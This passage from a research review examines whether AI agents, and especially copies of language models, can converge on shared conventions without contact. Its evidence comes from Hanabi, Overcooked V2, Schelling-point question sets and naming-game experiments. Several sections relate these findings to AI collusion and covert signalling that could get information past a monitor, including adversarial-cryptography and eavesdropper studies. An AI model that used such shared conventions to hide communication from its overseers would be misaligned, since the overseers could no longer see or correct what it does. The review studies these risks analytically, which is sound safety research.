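Some private conventions survived Other-Play. One agent used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card". Swapping the colours doesn't change this rule, because it treats all colours alike. Dropping the worst of the 12 agents raised the average score across runs from 15.32 to 18.28. Agents with the simplest networks cooperated almost perfectly across runs, but different strategies appeared as the networks became more complex. So Other-Play removes only the conventions that depend on symmetries the designer listed, and a complex enough network can find others.

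Hu and colleagues also tested the method with 20 people from a board game club, who averaged 15.75 points with an Other-Play agent and 9.15 with a self-play agent. But in experiments by Yu, Qiu and colleagues, Other-Play lowered the scores across runs for all three training methods. For SAD, the score fell from 14.12 to 11.35.

*K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (Cui, Hu and colleagues, 2022) starts every run with a player that moves at random, so its hints can't mean anything beyond their literal content. Each new player learns to do as well as possible with the previous one. In principle, the result depends only on the starting player, so separate runs should end up alike. But when the researchers trained the players one after another, each adapted too closely to the one before and arbitrary conventions returned. Training all the players at the same time reduced this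 problem. Runs with the same starting point may therefore still develop different conventions if small accidents accumulate during training.

### When language models write the strategies

Other-Play deprives agents of focal points by hiding the labels. Language models read and use the labels, which can help them agree or give them more ways to disagree. Hayler and colleagues asked five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, to write programs to play small coordination games. The models had one attempt at each program and knew that the programs would have to work with partners from other runs.

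In the game with the cat, the dog and the light, many programs relied on an ordering, but not the same one. Some put cat before dog and on before off, so "on" meant cat. Others treated off and on as 0 and 1, so "off" meant cat. Even alphabetical order depends on the language, since in German dog (*Hund*) comes before cat (*Katze*).

The programs did converge in another small game, where they had to pair the letters A and C with the numbers 1 and 2. Separate runs paired A with 1 and C with 2, and their cross-play scores were nearly perfect. Reinforcement-learning methods that ignore labels choose a safer and less rewarding option in this game. But in a similar game that rewarded the opposite pairing more, some runs chose the natural order and others chose the higher reward, so cross-play scores fell. Choices also split in a lever game, where the best lever gave a reward of 1.01 and another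 had a big red arrow. Claude Opus 4.5 followed the arrow in all six runs, while Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the higher reward. A shared prior therefore produces agreement only if agents also agree on when to follow it.

Models can also overestimate how much they share with their own copies. When GPT-5.2 chose its moves directly in the cat-and-dog game, it removed the wall about 75% of the time, which showed its partner the animal. After the researchers told it that its partner was an identical copy, it removed the wall only about 5% of the time. The rest of the time, it turned on the light whichever animal it saw, so the light gave its partner no information.

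In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (November 2026) returned to the question with newer models and a different procedure. They used coding agents, which are language models with tools for editing files and running programs. Each agent had two hours to write a strategy as a program, test it, and revise it. The finished program played without further help from the model.

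Each run had a fresh session and workspace, with no access to the internet or to other runs' programs, histories or results. The standard test paired a program with a copy of itself, but agents could also write other partners to test it with, as Claude Fable 5.1 did. The instructions were worded differently for each run, but all asked the agents to maximise the score with independently written partners and to avoid "a private convention" that worked only between copies. Each model produced six programs per game, and each pairing played 1,024 games.

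One of the games was Overcooked V2, in which two cooks prepare dishes together, but often only one can see which dish to make. A correct delivery earns 20 points and a wrong one loses 20. The table gives a program's average score with its own partner, followed by the score across runs. The second column shows an older result for ordinary self-play training.

| Kitchen layout | Self-play training | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
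|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demo Cook Simple | 172 / 36 | 198 / 197 | 198 / 191 | 200 / 196 |
| Demo Cook Wide | 195 / 40 | 202 / 193 | 213 / 211 | 212 / 203 |
| Grounded Simple | 154 / −55 | 139 / 130 | 138 / 137 | 134 / 134 |
| Grounded Ring | 164 / −12 | 147 / 130 | 152 / 150 | 158 / 130 |
| Test-time Simple | 145 / −81 | 172 / 168 | 161 / 155 | 174 / 172 |
| Test-time Wide | 194 / −30 | 209 / 120 | 214 / 177 | 231 / 218 |

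On the first layout, agents trained by self-play lost 136 points when their partner changed, while Claude Fable 5.1 lost 4. Language models lost more in other cases. On Test-time Wide, Claude Opus 5 fell from 209 to 120 and GPT-6 Astra from 214 to 177. On Grounded Ring, Claude Fable 5.1 fell from 158 to 130. Weaker models did much worse on some layouts. On Test-time Simple, GPT-5.5 scored 127 with its own partner and 33 with a partner from another run.

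The second game was Yokai, in which players secretly inspect and move face-down cards and give hints, trying to group the cards by colour. With nine cards and perfect memory, a standard reinforcement-learning method scored 7.5 with its own partner but 1.6 with partners from other runs. Other-Play scored 4.8 with partners from other runs, compared with 7.3 for GPT-6 Astra and 7.0 for Claude Fable 5.1. With imperfect memory, the two models scored 6.5 and 6.9, compared with 5.7 for pairs of people in a sample of only 25 games. With sixteen cards, both models scored 8.0 with partners from other runs, but Claude Opus 5 scored 4.2, down from 6.1 with its own partner.

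Programs written by models from different companies also worked together. In every Overcooked V2 and Yokai setting that Chirra and colleagues tested, these mixed pairs scored higher than the best earlier method did across its own runs. The most capable models generally made the best mixed pairs, and GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 scored highest together. Some pairings still scored lower than in self-play.

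This is a large change from the failures that Hayler and colleagues found. The instructions can't explain the difference, because the researchers in both studies asked for compatibility. Better models and repeated revision both contributed. Without revision, GPT-6 Astra still beat the strongest reinforcement-learning method across runs in nine of ten settings. In all 30 comparisons, which covered three models, revision improved on the coding agents' first submitted program.

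The games also differ in whether a player can learn what a partner's signals mean. In the cat-and-dog game, one player sends a single signal and the other has no chance to learn. Progress on this game has been uneven. Hayler and colleagues found that the newer GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than GPT-5.2. In Overcooked V2, where a partner can learn during play, programs by GPT-5.6 Sol scored between 129 and 202 across runs.

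Memorised solutions are unlikely to explain the results. GPT-6 Astra couldn't name any of the six kitchen layouts or describe their coordination problems. The programs also did well on two layouts that Chirra and colleagues designed for the study. On one of them, Pipeline Cook, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 80 with its own partner and 75 across runs, compared with 80 and 36 for self-play training. But even without having memorised the benchmark, models could share general associations about what a held onion or a marked counter might mean. Chirra and colleagues acknowledge that such shared knowledge may have helped and don't try to measure how much.

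A recent reinforcement-learning method for Hanabi rewards agents for keeping their choices varied during training. Its agents scored 24.48 with their own partners and 24.43 with partners from other training runs, so the gap that Hu and colleagues found has almost disappeared. Yet the same agents scored only 4.41 with a bot that follows human conventions. Their shared training method made them compatible with each other but not with outsiders, although they were not trained for secrecy.

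Claude Fable 5.1 showed the opposite pattern. Its programs scored lower across runs, at 19.50, but scored 14.87 with the human-style bot, even though the researchers hadn't given them the conventions. The model had probably learned something about human play from text, since it earned 86% of the points in a test of the same conventions. When the researchers provided a written description of the conventions, the score with the bot rose to 20.25, close to the 21.05 that the bot gets with itself.

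A small extra reward can also determine which convention agents learn in self-play. Cui and colleagues rewarded an agent for colour hints early in training, and it came to prefer them. Chirra and colleagues trained neural networks by self-play while also rewarding them for imitating a program that followed the human conventions. When the program came from Claude Fable 5.1, the networks scored 23.98 across runs and 21.69 with the human-style bot. Separate runs may therefore share a convention because something outside the game favoured it in all of them.

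### Did separate runs find the same code?

Players can get high cross-play scores without a shared code, and the published programs for Overcooked V2 often did without one. On the Grounded layouts, a player can press a button that shows both cooks the recipe, but loses 5 points for doing so. A program by GPT-6 Astra presses it only once the other cook needs the information. On the Demo layouts, the cook who knows the recipe can put the first ingredient into a shared pot, and the other cook fetches more of the same. Players who have never played together can understand these signals because their meaning is obvious from the kitchen.

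A monitor could understand them for the same reason, since an observer who sees the display or the pot learns the recipe just as the second cook does. Success on these four layouts is therefore weak evidence about covert conventions, which must be clear to a stranger but not to the monitor.

The Test-time layouts come closer, because the players have to use signals with no built-in meaning. Some programs learn their partner's signalling code during the game. One cook written by Claude Fable 5.1 tracks 17 possible explanations of its partner's behaviour, including that it means nothing, and updates them after each delivery. One sender written by GPT-6 Astra records what the cook does after each signal, repeats the signals that worked and tries others when the cook does nothing.

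The programs also started from different codes. On Test-time Simple, a Claude Fable 5.1 program used one marker for one recipe and two for the other. A GPT-6 Astra program for the same layout slightly preferred to use one marker for either recipe, placed at a different end for each. If programs can learn each other's codes, they can do well together without starting from the same one, so the close link seen in Hanabi between similarity and cross-play need not hold for them. An agent that leaves a single message for a stranger can't learn this way.

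The agents also had explicit instructions to be compatible. Chirra and colleagues tested how much this mattered by asking the same models to maximise only the self-play score. More capable models scored higher with their own partners, but the gap between their self-play and cross-play scores was larger. Greater capability made the models better at whichever goal they had, so it doesn't by itself lead to a common code. Agents trying to get information past a monitor to their regular partners would be closer to the self-play condition. If they were trying to be understood by strangers, they would be closer to the original condition, but without a shared instruction to be compatible.

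### Signalling in front of an eavesdropper

Hanabi, Overcooked V2 and Yokai have no monitor. Players lose nothing when an outsider understands their signals, so these games can't show whether agents would converge on signals that outsiders misread. A few smaller experiments have included an eavesdropper.

Abadi and Andersen (2016), in *Learning to Protect Communications with Adversarial Neural Cryptography*, trained three small neural networks: a sender, a receiver, and an eavesdropper that tried to reconstruct the sender's messages. The sender and receiver shared a secret key that the eavesdropper lacked, and training rewarded them when the receiver recovered the message and the eavesdropper did no better than guessing. The eavesdropper also kept learning, like an adaptive monitor. In the run they plot, it at first improved along with the receiver, then got worse as the sender and receiver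 changed their code. Ten of 20 runs met the researchers' own standard for success.

There is little reason to expect the ten successful pairs to share a code. Abadi and Andersen point out that many solutions are equally good, and that their network design made all the codes in one simple family equally likely. With 16-bit keys, that family alone has about 21 trillion members. They examined the code from one successful run and didn't compare codes across runs, so the experiment doesn't show whether the pairs' codes matched. Each pair also had a shared key, an advantage that agents without prior contact wouldn't have.

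In *Emergent Covert Signaling in Adversarial Reference Games*, Yu, Mu and Goodman (2022) trained a speaker and a listener to communicate what the speaker was referring to without revealing it to an adversary. The pair could learn covert signalling if they had extra training time or knowledge that the adversary lacked. Training against the adversary also led the pair to use fewer messages, each with more meanings. The languages of different pairs could therefore look more alike even if the pairs couldn't understand each other.

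*Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reported that models with similar architectures and training can independently develop covert protocols that outsiders find hard to interpret. Similar training may make two groups more likely to develop the same protocol, but the fact that groups can develop protocols independently doesn't show that their protocols match. To show that, researchers would need high cross-play scores between the groups while the eavesdropper still failed.

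## Language models that must match without any contact

Agents that have never practised together can rely only on their own preferences and their guesses about each other. Researchers have tested language models in this situation by asking them to choose separately and scoring them on whether their choices match. Some studies also had the models answer without any reason to match, which shows how often they agree without trying.

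### Questions first put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham

Aharon and colleagues took 28 multiple-choice questions from experiments that Nicholas Bardsley and colleagues had run on about 50 people. Fourteen questions came from Amsterdam and 14 from Nottingham, and none has a right answer. The options in one are Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night and Wednesday evening. The researchers tested more than 20 models and asked each question 90 times, 30 in each of three random orders of the options.

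A model told to "pick" earned points for any choice. In the "guess" condition, it had to name another language model's choice, and in the "coordinate" condition, both models had to choose the same option.

The main analysis pooled seven open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and GPT-oss families. The models agreed more than people did under "pick", but their lead shrank under "guess" and "coordinate". Under those two instructions, they stayed competitive on the Amsterdam questions, but people were clearly ahead on the Nottingham ones. The table scores two of the families separately on the normalised coordination index, which is 1 for random choice and 5 if everyone chooses the same one of five options.

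| Questions | Who answered | Pick | Guess | Coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | People | 1.12 | 1.27 | 1.85 |
| Amsterdam | Llama models | 2.02 | 1.79 | 2.24 |
| Amsterdam | Qwen models | 1.77 | 1.82 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham | People | 1.20 | 1.98 | 2.18 |
| Nottingham | Llama models | 2.21 | 2.01 | 2.50 |
| Nottingham | Qwen models | 1.99 | 2.11 | 2.14 |

People who are only picking follow their own tastes, which differ, so they barely beat the chance score of 1. When they have a reason to match, they set their tastes aside and look for something their partner will also see. In Nottingham, this raised their score from 1.20 to 2.18. The models' tastes are much more alike, and their scores rose less, from 2.21 to 2.50 for Llama and from 1.99 to 2.14 for Qwen. Llama showed about four fifths of its final above-chance agreement before it had any reason to match, compared with about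 a sixth for people.

Some of the models' agreement under "pick" may come from nothing more than the order of the options. Aharon and colleagues found that models often chose the first one, sometimes explaining that another language model would probably do the same. Suppose a model always takes the first of five options, and the three random orders begin with three different options. Each of those options then gets 30 of the 90 choices, so the normalised index is

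$$5 \times \frac{3 \cdot 30 \cdot 29}{90 \cdot 89} \approx 1.63.$$

That is already above the human score of 1.20, if the score pools all three orders. Always picking the first item guarantees a match when two agents read the same list in the same order, but it works poorly when the orders differ.

### Why Nottingham went badly

On four of the Nottingham questions, different answers stood out to the models than to people. Given five times of the week, people trying to match overwhelmingly chose Saturday night, while the models split between two answers. Given Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario, people favoured Florida, while the models mostly took whichever option came first. Given the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, people favoured 2000 when guessing, while many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime number in the list.

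The strangest result came from the prizes question, where the options were to win champagne, chocolate, money, nothing or a trophy. People trying to match mostly chose money and scored 4.33. Models trying to match most often chose chocolate and scored 2.71, slightly below the 2.8 they scored when they picked without trying to match.

An extra hint often fixed these failures. When the researchers told the models to choose as a person from Nottingham would, nearly all of them chose Saturday night, and the score on that question rose to 4.74. The same hint didn't help with the five places, but a hint to choose the option most unlike the others led almost all the models to Ontario, the only one outside the United States. So the models could find a focal point once they knew what kind to look for, but without the hint they had several plausible rules and couldn't know which one their partner was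 using.

This also suggests why further reasoning did so little. Aharon and colleagues ran the two GPT-oss models at low, medium and high reasoning effort and found no reliable gain. The larger model often wrote a longer, more elaborate explanation and then chose the first option anyway. With the Nottingham hint and high effort, it often chose 1978 because the local football club, Nottingham Forest, won the league that year, and it chose red from a list of colours because the club plays in red. These answers are clever, but a partner has to make the same associations to match them.

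Hayler and colleagues also found that more reasoning had mixed effects in the game with the cat, the dog and the light. It made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 more likely to accept a smaller reward for the safe move, which shows the partner the animal. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4.1 Fast did worse with more reasoning because they more often made up a convention that their partner didn't share. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, found the safe strategy that some frontier models missed.

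### Model families and shared instructions

Agreement rose substantially when Aharon and colleagues scored each model family separately, because models in the same family have more similar favourites. They write that people in Nottingham still did better than single families when guessing or coordinating. But in their averages, Llama is ahead of people on both instructions, and Qwen is ahead on "guess" and 0.04 behind on "coordinate". The pooled models' poor result therefore comes largely from mixing families.

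Mixing models with people also lowered agreement. Replacing some of the people's answers with answers from the larger GPT-oss model cut the "coordinate" score by 0.54 in Amsterdam and 0.87 in Nottingham. The people and the model each had focal points, but these often differed.

A shared instruction can help models match more than a reason to match does. On the Amsterdam questions, telling Qwen to coordinate raised its score from 1.77 to 1.92. Placing it in Amsterdam and asking what a local person would like raised the score to 2.98, without telling it to coordinate. Hayler and colleagues gave different models the same short text of general principles for coordinating with strangers, which didn't name a convention for the cat-and-dog game. In that game, the models then consistently chose the safe move, which guaranteed 5 points.

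A company often gives thousands of deployed instances of a model the same long instructions. If those instances make the same choice, the cause may be a sentence in the instructions rather than the model's training. An investigator could tell the two apart by running the same model with different instructions.

### Habit or reasoning about the partner

Multiple-choice questions make matching easier by limiting the possible answers. *Can LLMs Coordinate?*, an experiment posted on the forum LessWrong, instead gave 75 open prompts, such as "an island" or "a surprising word", to five reasoning models from different companies: GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. Each model was told that it was playing with other AI models and earned a point for each one that gave exactly the same answer.

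GPT-5 did best, matching an average of 1.84 of the other four models per prompt, and Gemini did worst with 1.64. The five models scored 644 points in total. Each matching pair contributes two points, so 322 of the 750 possible pairs matched, or about 43%.

All five models answered 7 when asked for a number between 1 and 10, and "pond" when asked for "a minor lake". Four gave Springfield as a minor town in the USA. They didn't fully agree on an island or a moon. Grok named itself when asked for an AI model, and answered "llama" for "an animal" while the others chose dog or cat. The 43% figure is rough because each model answered each prompt only once, and a small difference in wording or a stray character counted as a miss.

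A commenter objected that this "isn't real coordination" and looked like shared bias, with the models repeating common patterns instead of thinking about each other. The experimenter replied with an extract from Claude's reasoning, in which it looked for a "Schelling point answer" that other models would also choose. The instructions hadn't used that term, so Claude had recognised the type of problem itself, but it might have given the same answer without doing so. The experimenter accepted that the experiment lacked a test asking for short answers without mentioning scores or other models.

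Ballestero and colleagues ran that test on a different set of questions. When there was no reason to match, even pairs of different models agreed more than people did, and they agreed more still when matching was rewarded. Both sides of the dispute were therefore partly right, since habit produced some agreement without a reward and the reward added more. The models' written reasoning referred to what a partner would find obvious and to rules that would single out one answer.

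Ballestero and colleagues told some models that they were facing an identical copy and others that they were facing another person. This changed what the models wrote about their partner but had little effect on how often they matched. Copies can match because they have the same habits, whether or not they are told that they are copies. In the cat-and-dog game, being told that they were playing a copy made Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think play worse, as it did GPT-5.2. The two smaller models' rate of safe moves when they saw a dog fell from more than 95% to about 50%.

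### When the partners need different roles

A payoff table removes most of the cultural associations that models could use to coordinate. Sinishaw and colleagues used such tables in about 53,000 one-round games between copies of the same model, testing 13 models. They rotated the labels of the options so that a preference for the first one wouldn't look like coordination.

Their benchmark is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Where a game has several symmetric equilibria, they used the one with the lowest total payoff. In a plain matching game with ten equally good options, this means that both players choose at random and match one time in ten. A pair that matched 55% of the time would score

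$$\frac{0.55 - 0.10}{1 - 0.10} = 0.5,$$

halfway from the benchmark to perfect play. In one of the paper's examples, two copies independently chose option A and earned 3 and 2 points, when the benchmark would have given each 1.2.

Gemini 3.5 Flash reached the best joint outcome in five of the seven types of two-player game, and GPT-5.6 Luna reached or came close to it in four. Scores stayed fairly steady as the number of options grew from two to ten. The open-weight models, which had 1 to 14 billion parameters, generally had positive scores in matching games, and the larger ones weren't consistently better. They did worst when the two copies needed to choose differently.

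Coordinating was harder in larger groups. In one game, two teams earned more the more similarly their members split among the options. With two options, eight of the eleven open-weight models scored below the benchmark. Gemma 4 e4B tied for the best score with two options, at 0.13, but scored −0.12 with three.

That game requires a team to split in the right proportions, which is a different problem from finding one meeting place. If each agent in a group of ten chooses the favourite place 80% of the time, all ten will choose it only about 11% of the time, but an agent that goes there is almost certain to find at least one other. A shared prior can therefore be too weak to bring a whole group together but strong enough to give nearly every agent a partner.

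Players can take different roles without talking if their circumstances differ. Aharon and colleagues tested this with the Bargaining Table, a game in which two players have positions on a board and each assigns every disk on it to one of them. If they name the same owner for a disk, that player gets its value, and if they disagree, both lose 20% of that value. When the larger GPT-oss model was paired with recorded human choices, the two sides earned a combined 61 points, compared with 51 for two people. Giving every disk to the nearer player earned 66 or 76 points, depending on which side used the rule. This works because the same rule gives the two players different disks.

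*High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) tested whether groups could develop roles through feedback. In the game, Group Binary Search, each player submits a number, and the group wins when the numbers add up to a hidden target. After each round, all players learn either whether the total was too high or too low, or exactly how far off it was. A game lasts at most 15 rounds. The study compared groups of 2 to 17 language models with earlier data from human groups of the same sizes.

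People made much better use of the exact error than the models did. Groups of two or three people needed an average of 4.3 rounds when they learned the exact error and 9.3 when they learned only the direction. The models ranged from 5.0 to 13.8 rounds with the exact error. With only the direction, the models averaged between 6.7 and 9.0 rounds, fewer than people needed, in every condition.

Players who know the exact error still have to divide up the correction. If three players are together 30 short and each adds 30, they overshoot by 60. On average, human groups corrected 77% of the error in the next round, and model groups corrected 139%. An error of 100 would therefore become 23 in the same direction for people and 39 in the opposite direction for models, so the models kept overshooting the target.

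Some people avoided this by keeping the same number for a whole game and letting others adjust, but no model did. In games with exact feedback, the share of people who did so rose from 4% in small groups to 19% in the largest. Mixing different models in one group didn't help, and medium or large mixed groups never solved a game with exact feedback within the limit.

Maini and colleagues used older models, including Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3, so the gap may be a different size in current ones. The mechanism is still relevant to agents under an adaptive monitor. If many similar agents learn at the same time that an option has become risky, and all respond in the same way, they may switch to the same alternative.

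### How alike models are when nobody asks them to match

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, looked for similarity in models' answers to ordinary requests. They collected about 26,000 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations and chose 100 of them. They then sampled 50 answers to each from more than 70 models, and they describe 25 of those models in detail.

They measured similarity with embeddings, lists of numbers that a separate model computes from a text so that texts with related meanings get similar lists. Two answers with identical embeddings have a similarity of 1. For 79% of model-request pairs, the model's 50 answers had an average similarity above 0.8. Between different models, average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Some overlaps were word for word. Two versions of Qwen, asked for a motto about success and wealth, both wrote "Empower Your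 Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

Their best-known example is a request for a metaphor about time. They describe the 1,250 answers as forming two visible groups, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (September 2026), Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues challenged how Jiang and colleagues interpreted these figures. Jiang and colleagues had compared their scores with those of randomly paired answers, which were usually to different requests and scored between 0.1 and 0.2. But any two sensible answers to the same request share a topic, some vocabulary and usually a format. The current text of *Artificial Hivemind* acknowledges that the random pairs show only the scale and aren't a matched baseline.

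For a fairer comparison, Schaeffer and colleagues took answers from 43 of the original models and paired those that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. When Claude Fable 5 labelled the idea in each answer, 20% of the different-idea pairs still scored above 0.8. When an algorithm grouped the answers by their embeddings, 32% did. The original study had found 61.2% of pairs above 0.8 even with a sampling method meant to increase variety, which is about two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas. Answering the same request therefore explains part of the apparent convergence, but not all of it.

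A second measure has a similar problem. Jiang and colleagues took the 50 most similar answers to each request and found that they came from about eight models on average. If each model had its own distinct style, all 50 would come from one model. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that they would come from about 22 models if the answers carried no trace of which model wrote them. Eight is between the two, and nobody has measured what 25 independent people would produce.

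For the metaphor example, however, Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 new answers from 15 models and found one dominant idea and many rare ones, with no sign of two main groups. A river appeared in 80.5% of the new answers and 90.2% of the original ones, while weaving appeared in only 3.3% of the original ones. One dominant answer is stronger evidence of convergence than two would be. Among the 617 new answers that offered a single metaphor, 85.1% used a river, so two drawn at random would both use one about 72% of the time.

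Time was an unusually favourable topic, however, as it was among the least varied of the twelve that Schaeffer and colleagues tried. People have also long compared time to a river, so the models may simply reflect what people write. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for comparison but suspected that most of the responses came from language models.

Other studies do compare models with people, though on different tasks. Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, gave standard creativity tests to people and a broad set of models. The models' answers resembled one another much more than people's did, even after the researchers allowed for differences in the answers' structure. On Ballestero and colleagues' short questions, each of the 16 models agreed with its own copies substantially more than people agreed with each other.

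These studies usually give every model the same request, whereas deployed agents have different tasks. Schaeffer and colleagues found that asking for a less typical metaphor reduced the share of the most common idea from 48% to about 34% of the answers they could classify. Ballestero and colleagues reduced agreement by giving the models different personas. But Jiang and colleagues still found word-for-word overlaps between answers to paraphrased requests.

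### What a shared prior can and can't explain

The best test of a shared prior is whether it persists when subjects have a reason not to match. Ballestero and colleagues rewarded some subjects for giving a different answer from their partner's. People then matched only 4% of the time, but copies of the same model still matched 27% of the time. The models often explained correctly that they should choose something obscure, and then chose the same obscure thing. They matched less often when told to write a long list of valid answers and choose one at random, so a lack of alternatives hadn't caused the matches.

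The pairs of models that agreed most without a reason to match also tended to agree most when matching was rewarded and when it was penalised. A shared prior therefore predicts much of what models do under either incentive. In a simulation of AI collusion, *More than Independent* (Tan, Olhava and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that copies of one model tend to favour the same place unprompted, while different models favour different places. It also found that greater capability doesn't reliably increase matching.

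Without contact, copies are therefore most likely to share a simple meeting place or a common habit. The evidence that they would share a code is weaker, since these tasks mostly require one answer. Models that match well on cities and numbers failed even on the single signal in the cat-and-dog game.

None of these tasks requires the chosen option to get past a monitor. The models could always give their favourite answer, and much of the measured agreement comes from that answer. In the metaphor task, Schaeffer and colleagues counted 1,229 comparisons in 750 answers, because some answers offered several, and 604 of the comparisons were to rivers. Two comparisons drawn at random match about 27% of the time. If a filter removed every river and the other shares scaled up proportionally, they would match about 13% of the time. These experiments don't show whether models that could see the filter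 would choose the same new favourite.

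## Language models that develop conventions by interacting

Agents that fail to match on the first attempt may still come to agree if they meet repeatedly and remember what happened. Researchers study this with the naming game, in which players meet in pairs and each proposes a name. Nobody sees the whole group, so a name becomes common only by spreading from one meeting to the next. Agents in one population are never independent, because the game is designed for them to copy each other. Comparing separate populations, which are independent, shows whether interaction leads to the same convention each time.

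### How a population settles on a name

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran the game with populations of 24 agents, all instances of one model. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three Llama models. Each meeting has three steps:

1. The program picks two agents at random.
2. Each agent reads the rules, a list of ten letters in random order, and a record of its last five meetings, with both players' choices and the points it earned.
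3. Both agents choose a letter at the same time. Each gains 100 points if the letters match and loses 50 if they don't.

The rules describe a game of 100 rounds against a single partner. They don't mention a population, and the agents earn nothing extra if the whole group agrees.

Most early meetings failed. Once a letter gained a lead, it spread quickly until every agent chose it. This happened by round 15 in all the models except Llama 2. If a round has as many meetings as there are agents, as in the group's later work, that is about 30 meetings per agent. Populations of 200 agents needed a similar number of rounds.

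When the list contained the whole alphabet, Llama 3 populations settled on A. Single agents with no history also overwhelmingly chose A, so a shared prior explains that result. When Llama 3.1 agents had to choose between Q and M, all 40 populations settled on M. A shared prior doesn't explain this, because agents with no history chose M 51% of the time, which was statistically indistinguishable from an even split.

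Flint Ashery and colleagues traced this collective bias to the way agents respond to mixed histories. After one meeting, an agent almost always repeated a letter that had succeeded and switched if it had failed, whichever letter it was. After two failures, the agent's choice depended on the letter. An agent that had tried M and then Q, and whose partner chose the other letter both times, went back to M 85% of the time. When the order was reversed, it went back to Q only 45% of the time. Over many meetings, such differences decide which letter becomes the convention, but asking single agents for their favourite letter would not reveal them.

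### Whether separate populations agree

The same experiment shows how often separate populations reach the same convention. The last column below gives the chance that two randomly chosen populations settled on the same letter, which is the coordination index applied to populations instead of agents. If each population chose at random, the expected value would be 50%.

| Model | Populations that chose M | Populations that chose Q | Chance that two match |
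|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 40 | 0 | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 | 40 | 0 | 100% |
| Llama 2 | 36 | 4 | 82% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26 | 14 | 53% |

Every one of these populations agreed internally, but the chance that two Claude populations chose the same option was barely above 50%. Agreement between populations also depended on the options. Llama 3 populations always chose X over Y and Alice over Bob, but they split 24 to 16 between F and J.

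Population size also affects how predictable the winning convention is. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, extracted the probability that a model chooses each word after every possible history, which let them simulate large populations without running the model at every meeting. They tested four models on eleven pairs of words. As populations grew, one word won more often, until every population that reached agreement chose it. With GPT-4o and one pair of words, the favoured word's share of wins rose from 63% to 72%, 98% and then 100% as populations grew. The size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

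Populations of different models can favour different words even when single agents behave almost identically. When the choice was between "her" and "his", populations of Qwen and Phi agents settled on "her", while populations of GPT-4o and Llama agents settled on "his". In another case, single Llama agents favoured one word, but populations of six or more favoured the other.

Tanaka (2026), in *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, explains the effect of size with a simple model. In his version of the game, agents get no reward. A speaker says a name, and the listener becomes a little more likely to say it too. One chance choice can therefore influence the next speaker and snowball into agreement. In a small population each choice has a large effect, so luck decides the winner. In a large one, the luck averages out and even a slight bias decides. With two names, the favoured one wins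 with a probability of about

$$P \approx \frac{1}{1+e^{-mNh/\alpha}},$$

where $N$ is the number of agents, $m$ the number of names in each message, $h$ the strength of the bias, and $\alpha$ how far a listener moves towards what it hears. Suppose that $m=1$, $\alpha=0.2$ and $h=0.01$. This bias is tiny, since it makes an otherwise neutral speaker say the favoured name 50.25% of the time.

| Agents in each population | Favoured name wins | Two separate populations match |
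|---|---|---|
| 8 | 60% | 52% |
| 24 | 77% | 64% |
| 80 | 98% | 96% |

Tanaka found the same pattern when GPT-4o agents chose between "Cat" and "Dog". The winning word varied between populations of 8 agents, but populations of 800 consistently chose "Cat". Two large deployments of one model could therefore end up with the same convention without contact, because each would amplify the same slight bias.

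*In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) questions whether such a result is still a norm, on the grounds that a norm must be able to turn out differently in different runs. Above the threshold size it no longer does, so the paper calls the regularity "social scaffolding" instead. Lewis's definition of a convention requires instead that the agents would have followed an alternative if the others had. A population could meet that condition even if the alternative never wins in practice. To test this, someone would have to make the alternative common and see whether the other agents follow it.

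### How many agents it takes to overturn a convention

Flint Ashery and colleagues started each population in complete agreement on one letter, then made some agents always choose the other. They increased the size of this committed minority until the rest of the population switched.

| Model | Population | Committed agents needed to replace M | Committed agents needed to replace Q |
|---|---|---|---|
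| Llama 3 | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

Llama 3.1 populations needed no committed agents to give up Q, because they drifted to M on their own. Llama 2 populations gave up M only when two thirds of the agents were committed to Q. Agents follow an alternative when enough others use it, but how many it takes varies greatly. Llama 3 agents remembered only three meetings in this test, so the models aren't strictly comparable.

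In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) repeated the test with smaller open-weight models. In experiments with people, the tipping point was between 21% and 25% of the group. He could estimate a tipping point for seven models. It was 20% for two of them and 30% or 40% for the other five. In two more models, even a 40% minority never tipped the group. The tipping point thus varies between language models, and the human figure is a poor guide to any particular one.

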